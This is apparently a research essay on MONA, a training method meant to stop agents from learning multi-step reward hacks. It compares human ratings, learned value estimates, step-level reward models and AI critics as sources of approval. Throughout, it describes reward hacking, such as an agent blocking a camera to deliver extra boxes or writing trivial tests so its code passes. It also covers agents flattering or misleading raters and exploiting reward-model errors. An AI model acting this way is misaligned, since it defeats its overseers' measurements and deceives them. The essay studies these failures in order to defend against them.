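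Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, asked how far ahead an agent should look when its reward comes from a person. They had 42 people train a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 cells by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each robot had one of five discount factors, from 0, where only the next reward counts, to 1, where all later rewards count in full. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been due to chance. Robots with a discount factor of 0 chose each move only for the reward it would bring next, so when they reached a goal 19 moves away, the trainers' key presses must have guided them towards it.

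Longer horizons probably failed because people give too much praise. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris-playing agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game. An agent that maximizes total future reward can do best by walking in a circle where praise outweighs punishment, since reaching the goal would end the episode. Knox and Stone found at least one such circle in the feedback models of 35 of the 42 trainers. In another experiment, they used recorded feedback from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as the task allowed, yet they collected more predicted human reward than with a discount factor of 0. Much as in the MONA experiments, a longer horizon produced a higher measured score and worse behaviour from the same feedback.

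However, Knox and Stone (2014) later found that agents could learn very well from human reward over long horizons when the task continued after the agent reached the goal. So human ratings do not have to be optimized myopically, and the reason to do so in MONA is to prevent reward hacks.

Human feedback also depends on what the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but slow route. People rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

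| Dog's behaviour in earlier rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen worse and criticism from the rest. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore read human feedback as an advantage, which is how much better a step is than the agent's usual behaviour:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

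Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected value if the agent follows its current policy. As a good step becomes habitual, its advantage shrinks towards zero. This would explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, although they may also have grown tired.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, instead use the best possible behaviour as the baseline. In their model, a person comparing two stretches of behaviour prefers the one that departs less from an optimal plan. For example, if every move loses one point, a short walk towards the goal scores the same as an equally long walk away from it. A rater who only added up the points would be indifferent, while one who looked ahead would choose the walk towards the goal. The same group had found earlier that this model fits human preferences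 better than adding up the points.

If ratings work this way, the best-rated step is the best step, so the agent doesn't need to plan beyond it. Training it to add up future ratings wastes computation, and small errors in the estimated ratings can let the agent raise its total by going in circles, a behavior Knox and Stone also found. However, Knox and colleagues generated the preferences for these experiments from their own model, so the experiments show only what would follow if people judged this way.

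The two baselines also imply different assumptions about who finishes the task. A rater who gives the advantage over current behaviour assumes that the agent will carry on as it does now, while one who gives the advantage over the best behaviour assumes that someone will finish the task perfectly. The second rater may therefore approve the start of an excellent plan that this agent will botch. Raters probably switch between these assumptions unless the instructions say who continues.

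Developers already do something close to myopic training on such ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of tuning chatbots, people compare replies and developers train the chatbot to give the kind they prefer. Lindner told Filan that RLHF is in a sense MONA already, because developers typically optimize a single reply. MONA would extend this to agents. A person might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

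### Scores, comparisons and disagreement

The shifting baseline does no harm when a rater scores several options for the same step at the same time, because it raises or lowers all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. It causes problems when a designer pools ratings from different stages of training. Thorough tests might get +0.2 while the agent usually writes trivial ones, and −0.1 once it usually writes even better tests. The pooled scores would then depend on when people gave them as well as what they thought. Written descriptions of what each score means should help, as should asking raters to compare two steps from the same situation, since the baseline then cancels out.

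Comparisons don't produce a score directly. The usual model, which Knox and colleagues also use, assumes that the chance of preferring step $a$ to step $b$ depends on the difference between their underlying scores:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(A(a)-A(b))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. If three out of four raters prefer $a$, the estimated difference is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Only differences between scores matter, and their scale is arbitrary, so if the agent also earns an immediate reward, the designer has to decide how much of that reward equals a difference of 1.1.

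This model treats disagreement as a sign that two steps are close in value, but it can also mean that one rater noticed something the others missed. Suppose two raters give a step 0.80, while a third sees that it disables a check and gives it 0.10. The average is 0.57, which is higher than the 0.50 that all three give an honest alternative. Using the lowest score would block the step, but it would also block a good, unusual plan whenever one rater failed to understand it. It would be better for raters who disagree to exchange their reasons and then score the step again, still without seeing any results. Lindner similarly suggested that a team of Go experts could debate a surprising move before deciding whether to approve it.

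Each rating must also apply only to the step it was given for. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm applies feedback to earlier decisions as well, with less weight on older ones. This makes sense for a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds, because human feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. In a MONA set-up, the algorithm would credit earlier steps with approval for later ones, which would partly restore the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

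### How far people can see

In the invented test-writing example, suppose that people see the value of thorough tests, find trivial ones poor but harmless, and distrust the unusual ones:

| Source of the score | Thorough | Trivial | Unusual | Tests chosen | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.95 | Unusual | 0 |
| Outcome reward | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Trivial | 0.65 |
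| People's ratings | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Thorough | 0.15 |

The ratings are inaccurate for all three options and reverse the order of the last two, but they still avoid most of the loss from outcome reward. The remaining loss of 0.15 occurs because the raters don't understand the unusual tests.

The commenter who proposed the protocol for written reasoning would tell raters to reward clarity as well as progress. Raters would score a leap they can't follow, even a correct one, below a series of clear steps to the same conclusion. This suits MONA's aim of keeping the agent to plans that people understand, but it makes the ratings a less accurate measure of true value.

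The size of the loss in real work is much harder to estimate. The experiments with robots and virtual dogs show foresight on small maps where the trainer could see the goal and knew how to reach it. A trainer judging a software project or a research plan has neither advantage. The main argument for optimism is Lindner's, that people can recognise research proposals they would not have thought of. He expects that feedback from him could train an agent to be much better at research than he is, and that feedback from stronger researchers could take it further. But an idea that seems excellent on paper may still fail, and Lindner's experience does not show that the ideas he finds convincing tend to work.

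A better test would have experts rate a set of proposals and other people carry them out. A new group would then judge the results without knowing the original ratings. The set should include proposals that the experts rated poorly, to find any good ones they rejected. It should also include proposals from the agent itself, in case they seem better when read than they prove to be when carried out.

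In such a study, the best-rated proposals will usually turn out worse than their ratings, even if the raters are unbiased. Suppose that true values and rating errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A proposal rated 2 points above average will then turn out, on average, only 1 point above average, because half of its apparent lead came from rating error. A fall in scores after execution is therefore not enough to show poor foresight. It matters more how much better the results would have been if the experts had chosen differently. If scores for the agent's proposals fall further than those for human proposals with the same initial ratings, the raters are probably overrating the agent's work in particular.

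Filan proposed a cheaper test of how much better an evaluator is at judging actions than at thinking of them. A Go program as good as a strong amateur would assess positions, and its assessments would serve as approval for a MONA agent. The test would measure how much better than the amateur the agent becomes. Filan thought the amateur's assessment would not favour AlphaGo's 37th move, but a top professional's at the time might have. Go is convenient because stronger programs can check the answers. A good result would therefore be only weak evidence about fields where nobody can check the answers, which is where MONA is most useful.

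### Fooling the rater in a single step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks such as flattery. Farquhar and colleagues cite several demonstrations of reward hacking by language models, including *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024). If Lindner is right that ordinary RLHF is already close to MONA, the ways chatbots mislead their raters are a fair guide to how a MONA agent would mislead its raters.

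An explanation from the agent can reduce or increase the loss. In the test-writing example, people rate the unusual tests 0.40. A good explanation might raise that by 0.35 to 0.75, which is higher than the rating of the thorough tests and removes the loss. But a persuasive case for the trivial tests could also raise their rating by 0.35, from 0.50 to 0.85, and increase the loss to 0.65. The designer therefore needs to know whether explanations raise the ratings of good steps more than those of bad ones. To find out, the designer could have some raters score a sample of steps with the explanations and others score it without them, then compare the true value lost in each case.

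One reader of the blog post doubted that the method would survive this pressure and expected training to produce actions that look good to the judge but don't accomplish anything. One reply was that fooling a person about a single step is harder than fooling them about the result of a task lasting weeks, so MONA still improves on the usual alternative. With a person involved throughout, the agent at least wouldn't learn obviously bad actions. This seems right when the step is a short action whose purpose the rater can check. It is less convincing when the step is a long report, which can contain as much misleading argument as a finished project. Filan similarly told Lindner that an AI doesn't need very long to corrupt a rater's judgement by flattery.

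The size of the step is therefore part of the rating protocol. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. Lindner's advice to Filan is to use the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic damage or set up a plan that people can't recover from. He would look for that limit by working out how a model might cause harm in a given time and by testing how well the overseers judge steps of different lengths. The two limits can differ. For example, people might judge an hour of programming accurately when the agent could do serious damage in a minute, and the designer should then use the shorter step.

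### Showing the rater what would happen

Liang and co-authors use simulated consequences to counter flattery, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Suppose a chatbot assures a customer that a camera is waterproof when it isn't. A rater who sees only the reply may like it, but one who also sees a simulation in which the customer takes the camera swimming will probably rate it lower. The rating then reflects how useful the advice was instead of how pleasant it was to read.

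Simulated hindsight corrects the rater when it reveals something closer to the true value, but makes a hack more convincing when it reveals only the measured score. In the test-writing example, the rating goes up if the rater sees the agent's program pass the agent's own trivial tests, and goes down if the rater sees someone use the program on real data and get wrong answers.

Farquhar and colleagues would rather deal with flattery by giving raters better help. They also object that hindsight can bring back multi-step reward hacks, citing the loan experiment with the frozen model, which only partly supports the objection. No person watched the simulated decisions, so nobody could have noticed that they followed nationality. A human rater might catch a crude hack after seeing its consequences. But a rater who saw one loan at a time would probably have missed this one, since each summary looked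 reasonable and the pattern appeared only across many applications.

The choice between hindsight and foresight probably depends on the task. When a chatbot gives one piece of advice and takes no further action, the main danger is misleading advice, so showing raters simulated consequences seems worthwhile. An agent that acts hundreds of times and can affect what its raters will see has many more ways to make the outcome look good, which makes the argument for withholding consequences much stronger.

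### The cost of asking people

Careful ratings are slow. If training needs scores for 100,000 steps and each takes ten minutes, the ratings will take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for ten people. Three independent ratings per step would take 50,000 hours. Using two raters per step and adding a third only when they disagree would reduce this to about 36,700 hours if they disagree on a fifth of the steps.

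An overseer who must imagine how a change to a large program will work out needs time to read the code, so ten minutes is not as long as it may seem. In the earlier experiments, the simulated robot moved every 0.8 seconds, and trainers could respond almost at once because they only had to see whether it was heading the right way.

Longer steps reduce the number of ratings each task needs. If a task takes the agent eight hours, 100,000 ratings cover about 208 tasks at one rating per minute of work, and 12,500 tasks at one per hour. Rater time falls by less than the number of ratings, because an hour of work takes longer to assess than a minute. Longer steps also leave more room for single-step reward hacks.

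Lindner told Filan that approval feedback is expensive and probably costs more than MONA saves in computation. He also said that in some experiments, agents found good first steps more easily under MONA, then explored further from those steps and learned more from the same amount of data, which could reduce the number of ratings needed. He gave no figures and said the method's overall efficiency was still an open question. For most large training runs, people will probably be able to rate only a sample of the steps, and a model trained on their ratings will have to score the rest.

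## Learned estimates of long-run value

Developers can train a model to score steps in place of people, using either overseers' predictions about each step or the outcomes of the episodes. Both kinds of model take the situation and a proposed step as input and return a number that serves as $r_A$ in the MONA objective. But a forecast model, trained on overseers' predictions, scores a step by how promising it would look to them, while a value estimate, trained on outcomes, scores it by how much reward has tended to follow similar steps.

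In the test-writing example, this difference decides which tests the agent writes. Suppose the developer trains a model until it predicts the average label for each option:

| Labels | Thorough | Trivial | Unusual | Tests chosen | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Thorough | 0.15 |
| Half ratings, half measured scores | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Trivial | 0.65 |
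| Measured scores | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Trivial | 0.65 |

If a share $w$ of the labels comes from measured scores, the trivial tests get $0.50+0.50w$ and overtake the thorough ones once $w$ exceeds 0.4. A developer could easily exceed that share, because ratings take staff time and measured scores take almost none.

Developers can build a forecast model the same way they build reward models for ordinary RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number. In the simplest version, this number is a weighted sum of the model's internal features, of which LLaMA 7B has 4,096. Fitting the weights to people's comparisons is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

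Such a model could score every step 3 points too high in one situation and 2 points too low in another, and still fit the comparisons perfectly. These errors don't affect myopic training, but training on the sum of the scores would teach the agent to seek out situations where the model's scores are too high.

Results can also influence a forecast model that was not trained on them. Suppose a developer builds 16 forecast models, trains an agent with each, and keeps the one whose agent gets the best measured score. This choice carries at most four bits of information about results, while pass or fail labels on 100,000 steps can carry up to 100,000 bits. The choice can still do harm if one of the 16 models happens to overrate trivial tests, because its agent will probably get the best measured score and the developer will keep that model.

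### What an exact value estimate teaches

Suppose the approval signal is the exact expected reward that a policy $\mu$ would earn if it took over after the agent's step. Adding the immediate reward gives the action value of the step under $\mu$:

$$r_I(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^\mu(s')\bigr]=Q^\mu(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. MONA teaches the agent to choose the step with the highest $Q^\mu$, so the effect depends on which policy $\mu$ is. (A builder should check that the value estimate doesn't already include the immediate reward. If it does, adding $r_I$ counts that reward twice and favours steps that pay early.)

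If $\mu$ is the agent's own current policy and the developer refits the estimate after every round of training, the method becomes equivalent to ordinary training. Refitting estimates how much the current policy earns from each state, and the myopic update then uses those values to improve every choice. Alternating between the two is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With exact values, the first round makes the last step of the task optimal, the second round makes the last two steps optimal, and so on. After $T$ rounds, the agent gets the highest possible measured score on a $T$-step task, even though no single update optimized beyond the next step.

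A simplified Camera Dropbox shows how a hack comes back. The agent starts with a policy that delivers one box and stops. Each delivered box earns 1 point, and blocking the camera loses 0.01. In the first round, the agent leaves the camera alone, because the current policy would still deliver only one box after blocking it, for a total of 0.99, less than the 1 point for delivering a box directly. But the agent also learns that if the camera is blocked and one box is already in the hole, pushing in the other earns a point. After refitting, the estimated value of blocking the camera is 1.99, compared with 1 for delivering a box immediately, so in the second round the agent learns to block the camera.

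In practice, value estimates are less exact. An estimate fitted to the agent's own episodes reflects the value of blocking the camera only if the agent sometimes blocks it. Ordinary training has the same limitation, so this limitation provides no extra protection by comparison.

To tell whether this has happened, someone assessing a set-up should check what its value network has to predict, since the network's presence in the training code is not enough evidence. In their coding and loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained a value-estimating language model alongside the agent, as policy-gradient methods often do to make learning steadier. But they had cut the episodes into single steps, so that model only had to predict the score of the current step.

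### Frozen and optimal reference policies

If $\mu$ stays frozen, the agent gets one round of improvement over it. This is Theorem C.4 of the MONA paper, which the discussion of human ratings introduced through an expert who takes over the task. The agent's policy $\pi$ chooses the step with the highest $Q^\mu$, so in every state

$$Q^\mu(s,\pi(s))\ge Q^\mu(s,\mu(s))=V^\mu(s)$$

Letting the agent choose one step before $\mu$ takes over therefore never lowers the expected reward. The same is true in the next state, so the agent can choose that step too, and so on until the end of the task. By comparison, Farquhar and colleagues describe imitating the expert as a zero-step improvement.

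In the simplified camera task, an agent trained this way does not tamper with the camera, because the frozen policy would not take advantage of the tampering. But each time the developer replaces the frozen policy with the newly trained agent, they carry out another round of policy iteration. After $k$ rounds with exact values, the agent does at least as well as one that plans $k$ steps ahead and then follows the original policy. Replacing the frozen policy monthly rather than hourly therefore delays the hack but may not prevent it.

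Freezing also doesn't protect against a hack that raises the reward of whoever continues the task. For example, a careful programmer who always writes correct code will pass trivial tests, so a value estimate based on the programmer's measured scores gives those tests 1.00. The frozen decision-maker in the loan experiment allowed hacking for the same reason. Theorem C.4 guarantees at least as much reward as the reference policy gets, and writing trivial tests is one way to meet that guarantee.

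If $\mu$ is an optimal policy, the resulting policy is optimal too (Theorem C.3). The step with the highest $Q^\mu$ is then one that an optimal policy could take, and an agent that always takes such a step is itself optimal. Farquhar and colleagues call this an existence proof that MONA can find the best policy for any task, given good enough approval. But "optimal" here means optimal for the specified reward. In Camera Dropbox, that reward is one point per box, so the policy that maximises it blocks the camera, and approval computed from that policy would train the agent to do the same.

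The team avoided this by computing approval from a different reward, which gave +1 for the first box and −1 for every later one. The agent never received this reward, but its approval came from a policy optimal for that reward. MONA's success with exact approval therefore shows what happens when an overseer already knows the true value of each position, but not whether a value estimate learned from the specified reward would be safe.

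The arithmetic suggests that even this approval leaves some incentive to hack. The agent still gets an immediate reward of one point for any box, so if it found the camera already blocked and one box in the hole, it would gain by pushing in the other. The approval prevents the hack mainly by giving the agent no reason to block the camera.

### How accurate an estimate must be

An imperfect estimate can cost something at every step. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return available after the agent takes step $a$, and suppose the total score $A=r_I+r_A$ is never more than $e$ away from it. If $a^*$ is the best step and $\hat a$ is the one with the highest score, then

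$$Q^*(s,a^*)\le A(s,a^*)+e\le A(s,\hat a)+e\le Q^*(s,\hat a)+2e$$

So one choice lowers the return by at most $2e$. The loss is largest when the estimate underrates the best step by $e$ and overrates another by the same amount. If an agent follows the scores for some number of steps and plays perfectly afterwards, each additional step of following them lowers its return by at most another $2e$. An agent that follows them for all $T$ steps therefore loses at most $2eT$.

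For a task with a total return between 0 and 1, the largest possible losses are:

| Steps in the task | Error of at most 0.005 | Error of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | No guarantee |

In the last cell, the formula gives a loss of 2, which is more than the agent could lose by failing completely. With 20 steps, the error must be below 0.025 for the bound to be informative.

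The bound is pessimistic, but the loss can reach it on some tasks. Suppose at each of 20 steps the agent can add either 0.01 or nothing to its return. An estimate that is 0.005 too low for the useful option and 0.005 too high for the useless one gives both the same score. If the agent then always chooses the useless option, it loses the full 0.20.

Most estimates will do better than this bound, because their errors often leave the ranking unchanged. But the bound holds only if the error stays below $e$ for every step the agent might try, and a low average error on a test set can't establish that.

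The bound also covers only the quantity the estimate approximates. If the estimate predicts the measured score to within 0.005, the agent is guaranteed to come close to the best measured score, which in the test-writing example means writing trivial tests. To guarantee anything about the code's true value, the developer would need an estimate close to that value everywhere, and nobody can collect labels of true value in the tasks MONA is meant for.

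### Step-level reward models

Developers who train language models on mathematical and other reasoning often use step-level reward models, which score each step of a written solution. Some of these scores are judgements of the step itself, often made without considering how the whole solution turned out. Farquhar and colleagues cite *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) as work on this type of feedback. A model that learns such judgements from people is a forecast model.

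Other labels come from rollouts, in which a language model finishes the problem several times from a given step. The label records how often the model reaches the right answer. These labels break the rule that approval must not depend on observed consequences, and Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024) among the automatic methods that the rule excludes. If the agent being trained generates the rollouts and the developer keeps refreshing the labels, the result is policy iteration again. If an older, frozen model generates the rollouts, the agent gets one round of improvement over that model.

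Labels from a few rollouts are also noisy. If a model succeeds half the time from some step, a success rate estimated from eight attempts has a standard error of about 0.18. Reducing that to 0.005 would take 10,000 attempts. A trained reward model needs far fewer attempts per step because it averages over many similar steps. However, it makes the same mistake on all the steps it treats as similar.

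A developer can instead reward progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success if a separate policy $\mu$ finishes the task. The score for a step is $Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$. Under MONA, subtracting $V^\mu(s)$ makes no difference, because it lowers every action's score in a given state by the same amount. The choice of $\mu$ matters more, because if $\mu$ can solve the problem from anywhere, or can't solve it at all, every step shows zero progress and the agent learns nothing. The most informative $\mu$ succeeds after some steps and fails after others.

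Ordinary training on the same progress scores removes any protection that a frozen $\mu$ gives. Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl(r_i+V^\mu(s_{i+1})-V^\mu(s_i)\bigr)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}r_i-V^\mu(s_1)$$

The value after the last step is zero, and the agent can't change the value of its starting state. An agent that maximises the sum of its progress scores therefore maximises the outcome reward, whichever policy $\mu$ is, though the scores may help it learn faster. A developer who wants a frozen reference policy to limit the agent has to train each step only on that step's score.

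Rollout labels can still suit school mathematics. When a problem has a fixed answer that the agent can't alter, the measured score is close to the true value, except for solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A developer can reasonably use rollout labels there and still reject them for a research agent whose results depend on its own reports.

### Random errors and learned errors

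The noise experiment in Camera Dropbox partly shows how MONA performs with an inaccurate value estimate. The noise was zero-mean Gaussian, and in one comparison its standard deviation was 0.9, almost as much as the reward for a box. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so the bound of $2eT$ guarantees that the agent loses less than one point only if the error is below 0.01.

Performance may have fallen gradually as the noise grew because moderate noise mostly causes mistakes that waste time, and only heavy noise often causes serious ones. Every step lowers the reward by 0.01, so a move away from the goal, which wastes two steps, is worth only 0.02 less than a move towards it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would rank the worse move higher about 44% of the time, which is close to chance. The same noise would almost never rank a move that loses a full point above a good one, but noise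 with a standard deviation of 0.9 would do so about 22% of the time.

Noise of this kind strikes good and bad steps alike, whereas a learned model makes related errors on similar steps. The approval that Heath computed from two classifiers, one for the intended behaviour and one for the hack, is a learned signal for the same task:

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
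| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

Only the last row is new evidence, since Heath took the others from data that the MONA team had released. Both classifiers were simple logistic models, which he trained on sampled combinations of time, state and action. The best run used 512 samples. He also tried 2,048 samples, longer optimization horizons and several ways of calibrating the probabilities, but strong hacking did not return in any of these runs.

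These runs are still weak evidence of safety, since they lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps and most used a single random seed. The best agent's true return was −0.363. If the original penalty of 0.01 per step still applied, an agent that wandered for all 50 steps and delivered nothing would have scored −0.50, so the best agent had learned little. Heath says his classifiers' signal may have been too weak to train any coherent policy, which would have kept the agent from learning either the hack or the task. Longer runs could show whether the agent eventually learns the task, the hack or neither.

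The labels depend on someone recognising hacks, but that person doesn't need to recognise all of them. Suppose that 90% of episodes in which the agent blocks the camera end in a hack and the rest fail. The labellers catch a share $c$ of the hacks and record the others as intended successes. The approval for blocking the camera is then

$$0.9(1-c)-0.9c=0.9(1-2c)$$

If an honest step leads to success 60% of the time and never to a hack, its approval is 0.6. The honest step scores higher than the hacking one as long as $c$ is above about 0.17, so the labellers can miss five hacks out of six. They can miss this many because the second classifier's output is subtracted, so every hack they catch lowers the approval of the step that led to it.

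But this arithmetic assumes that labellers are equally likely to catch any hack. If one type of hack fools them every time, $c$ is zero for that type, and the steps that prepare for it get an approval of 0.9. MONA is meant for exactly those hacks. A signal like Heath's could therefore help against hacks that people sometimes recognise, but a developer would still need another source of approval for hacks they never recognise.

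### When the agent finds the model's mistakes

Long training on a learned score often leads to over-optimization, where the learned score keeps rising while the true value levels off and then falls. Heath cites work by Gao and co-authors, who found this pattern when they trained policies on a learned reward model and judged them by a more trusted one. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still give over-optimization as the reason for keeping a language model close to its starting point, since it may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model without improving.

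A small calculation shows how the reversal can happen even with a very good model. Suppose the model scores ordinary steps perfectly, and their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One step in a thousand is a hack, which has a true value of −5 but always gets the highest score. The agent samples some number of steps and keeps the best-scored one:

| Steps sampled | Chance that a hack is among them | Average true value of the step kept |
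|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | About 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 |

As the search widens, it mostly finds better honest steps at first and then mostly finds the hack. A developer who tested the model on 100 random steps would have about a 90% chance of seeing no hack and concluding that the model was perfect.

The usual countermeasure is a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Training then maximises the expected score minus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each step by $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a hack starts with a probability of 0.1% and scores one point more than every other option. Its probability rises to 13% with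 $\tau=0.2$ and to 96% with $\tau=0.1$.

So the penalty works only if the developer chooses $\tau$ well. Farquhar and colleagues object that this is hard when the overseer can't detect the hack, and that distance from the original model isn't directly related to danger. A harmless change of writing style can alter many probabilities, and an agent may delete the wrong files by changing only a few words of a command.

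Under ordinary training, an agent can use one step to reach a situation where the model is badly wrong and benefit from the error later. MONA gives the earlier step no credit for that later benefit, so the agent learns to exploit only errors in the score of the present step. MONA does not prevent these single-step reward hacks, which need other defences.

Fresh labels can correct many of these errors, but their other effects depend on whether they are forecasts or results. A developer can collect the steps that the agent has come to prefer, ask overseers to forecast their value, and retrain the forecast model. This lowers the score of steps that the model overrates and people don't, and it adds no information about results as long as the overseers haven't seen any. If the developer uses results as labels instead, each update also makes the estimate better at predicting what the agent can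 earn from its own later behaviour, so the retraining is another round of policy iteration. A team that routinely retrains its approval model should therefore record the source of every new label.

### Move 37 and a proposed experiment in Go

According to Filan, professionals took AlphaGo's Move 37 seriously once they saw it but were not sure it was the best move. Taking it seriously would not have been enough to teach the move to an agent trained with MONA, because the agent learns to play a move only if the overseer scores it above every alternative.

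Filan also mentioned that modern Go programs rate Move 37 as good but rate some of AlphaGo's other unusual moves as bad. So even in a game with a perfectly specified reward, some of AlphaGo's surprising moves were mistakes, and the people watching had no sure way to tell which. An overseer who had approved every strange move because of AlphaGo's record would have approved the mistakes too.

In Filan's proposed Go experiment, approval would come from the value function of a program that plays at the level of a 5-dan amateur, a good player but much weaker than a professional. He also suggested a variant in which this program looks some moves ahead before giving its score. This could matter for openings that make sense to people only once they have seen the next ten moves or so, out of about 200 in a typical game.

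Theory gives little help in predicting the result. Under Theorem C.4, the agent will win at least as often as the amateur program if the opponent's play stays fixed and the values are exact, but the theorem doesn't show how much more often. For an agent that makes 100 moves in a game, the error bound is useful only if the estimates are within half a percentage point of the true winning chances in every position, and no amateur is that accurate. Lindner guessed that MONA could reach a significantly superhuman level in Go with a good enough signal, though it would miss some exceptional moves.

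The experiment should not require a prohibitive amount of compute. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that reached at least roughly professional strength after a week of training on several dozen graphics processors. It needed an estimated 30 to 100 times less self-play than the earlier Leela Zero to reach moderate to strong amateur level. Lindner agreed that such systems are no longer hard to train and said he would be excited to see the result, but he did not commit DeepMind to the work. Filan thought an enterprising graduate student could do it. Nobody seems to have published the experiment yet.

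The results of this experiment would depend on where the amateur's value function comes from. KataGo learns only from games against itself, so its value estimates reflect how those games ended. A weakened version would be a frozen value estimate rather than a model of an amateur's judgement, and it might respond to patterns that no amateur could explain. A more informative experiment would train one agent on that estimate and another on a model of the ratings that amateurs give to positions before they know who won. In Go, the measured score is the true value, so any difference in the agents' strength would show how much foresight the game results had added.

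## AI critics

A developer can also have a language model judge each step directly. This AI critic reads the task, the history and the proposed step, reasons about them in writing, and gives a score that serves as approval. The developer controls it mainly through written instructions, so unlike a forecast model, it needs no labels for the task. It can also score far more steps than people could. Its foresight depends on what the underlying model has learned about which steps tend to work, and its instructions determine how it uses that knowledge.

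### The question in the prompt

In the test-writing example, a developer could ask the critic either of two questions. A capable model can answer both, and its answer to the question about the score will resemble the forecast of the judge who predicted the measured score:

| Question | Thorough | Trivial | Unusual | Tests chosen | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a sound step towards correct code? | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Thorough | 0.15 |
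| Will this score well? | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Trivial | 0.65 |

The critic reads the same tests each time but ranks them in exactly opposite orders, depending on whether it is asked about soundness or the score. A better critic might recognise the merit of the unusual tests when asked about soundness, and nothing would be lost. If it were asked about the score, it would only become surer that trivial tests get full marks.

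The question "Will this step lead to success?" is vague because success could mean correct code or a high score, and the critic could judge by either. The prompt should therefore describe the true value concretely, for example by asking how well the finished program would handle untested inputs. It should probably also leave out how the training set-up computes the final reward. A critic given this information could warn about steps that exploit the calculation, but a developer can get such warnings from a separate model whose output doesn't affect training.

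### From a rubric to a score

Farquhar and colleagues suggest using variants of constitutional AI, in which a language model judges text against written principles, to identify steps that show good reasoning or practical sense. General principles apply to any task, but a rubric written for one task can be much more specific about what a good step needs.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, combined the two to train models to write research plans. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a valid plan from each of thousands of published papers. For each criterion, the critic lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates, for example by being too vague or having an overlooked flaw. The plan meets a criterion only if this list is empty, and its score is the share of criteria it meets. In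 early experiments, the team found these scores better grounded than the ones it got by asking directly for a verdict or a number.

The critic can read whatever a human rater could, including background material. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 was right on 42% of pairs without further reading and 53% with summaries of related papers. With only the abstracts, its accuracy fell to 39%, and it favoured older ideas. So a critic's accuracy can depend heavily on what it reads, and not all background material helps. The team also restricted the search to papers published before a cut-off date, so that the model couldn't look up the answer. Similarly, a critic with a search tool should not have access to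 the logs of the agent's earlier attempts.

It is harder to decide whether the critic should read the agent's private reasoning. The reasoning might reveal a bad plan, but if the critic's score is used to train the agent, the agent learns to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it does not show automated graders its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Goel and colleagues similarly let their model reason at any length but had the critic grade only the final plan. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its verdict is not used in the reward.

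The critic should reason before giving a number, so that the reasoning can influence it. This works best when the critic can break the question into small checks. The benefit is less clear for open-ended forecasts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained small models on a task like that of Wen and colleagues. A model that gave only a verdict was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.35% for one that wrote an explanation first. A designer might accept the lower accuracy, because written reasons let a person check whether the critic is judging merit or predicting a score.

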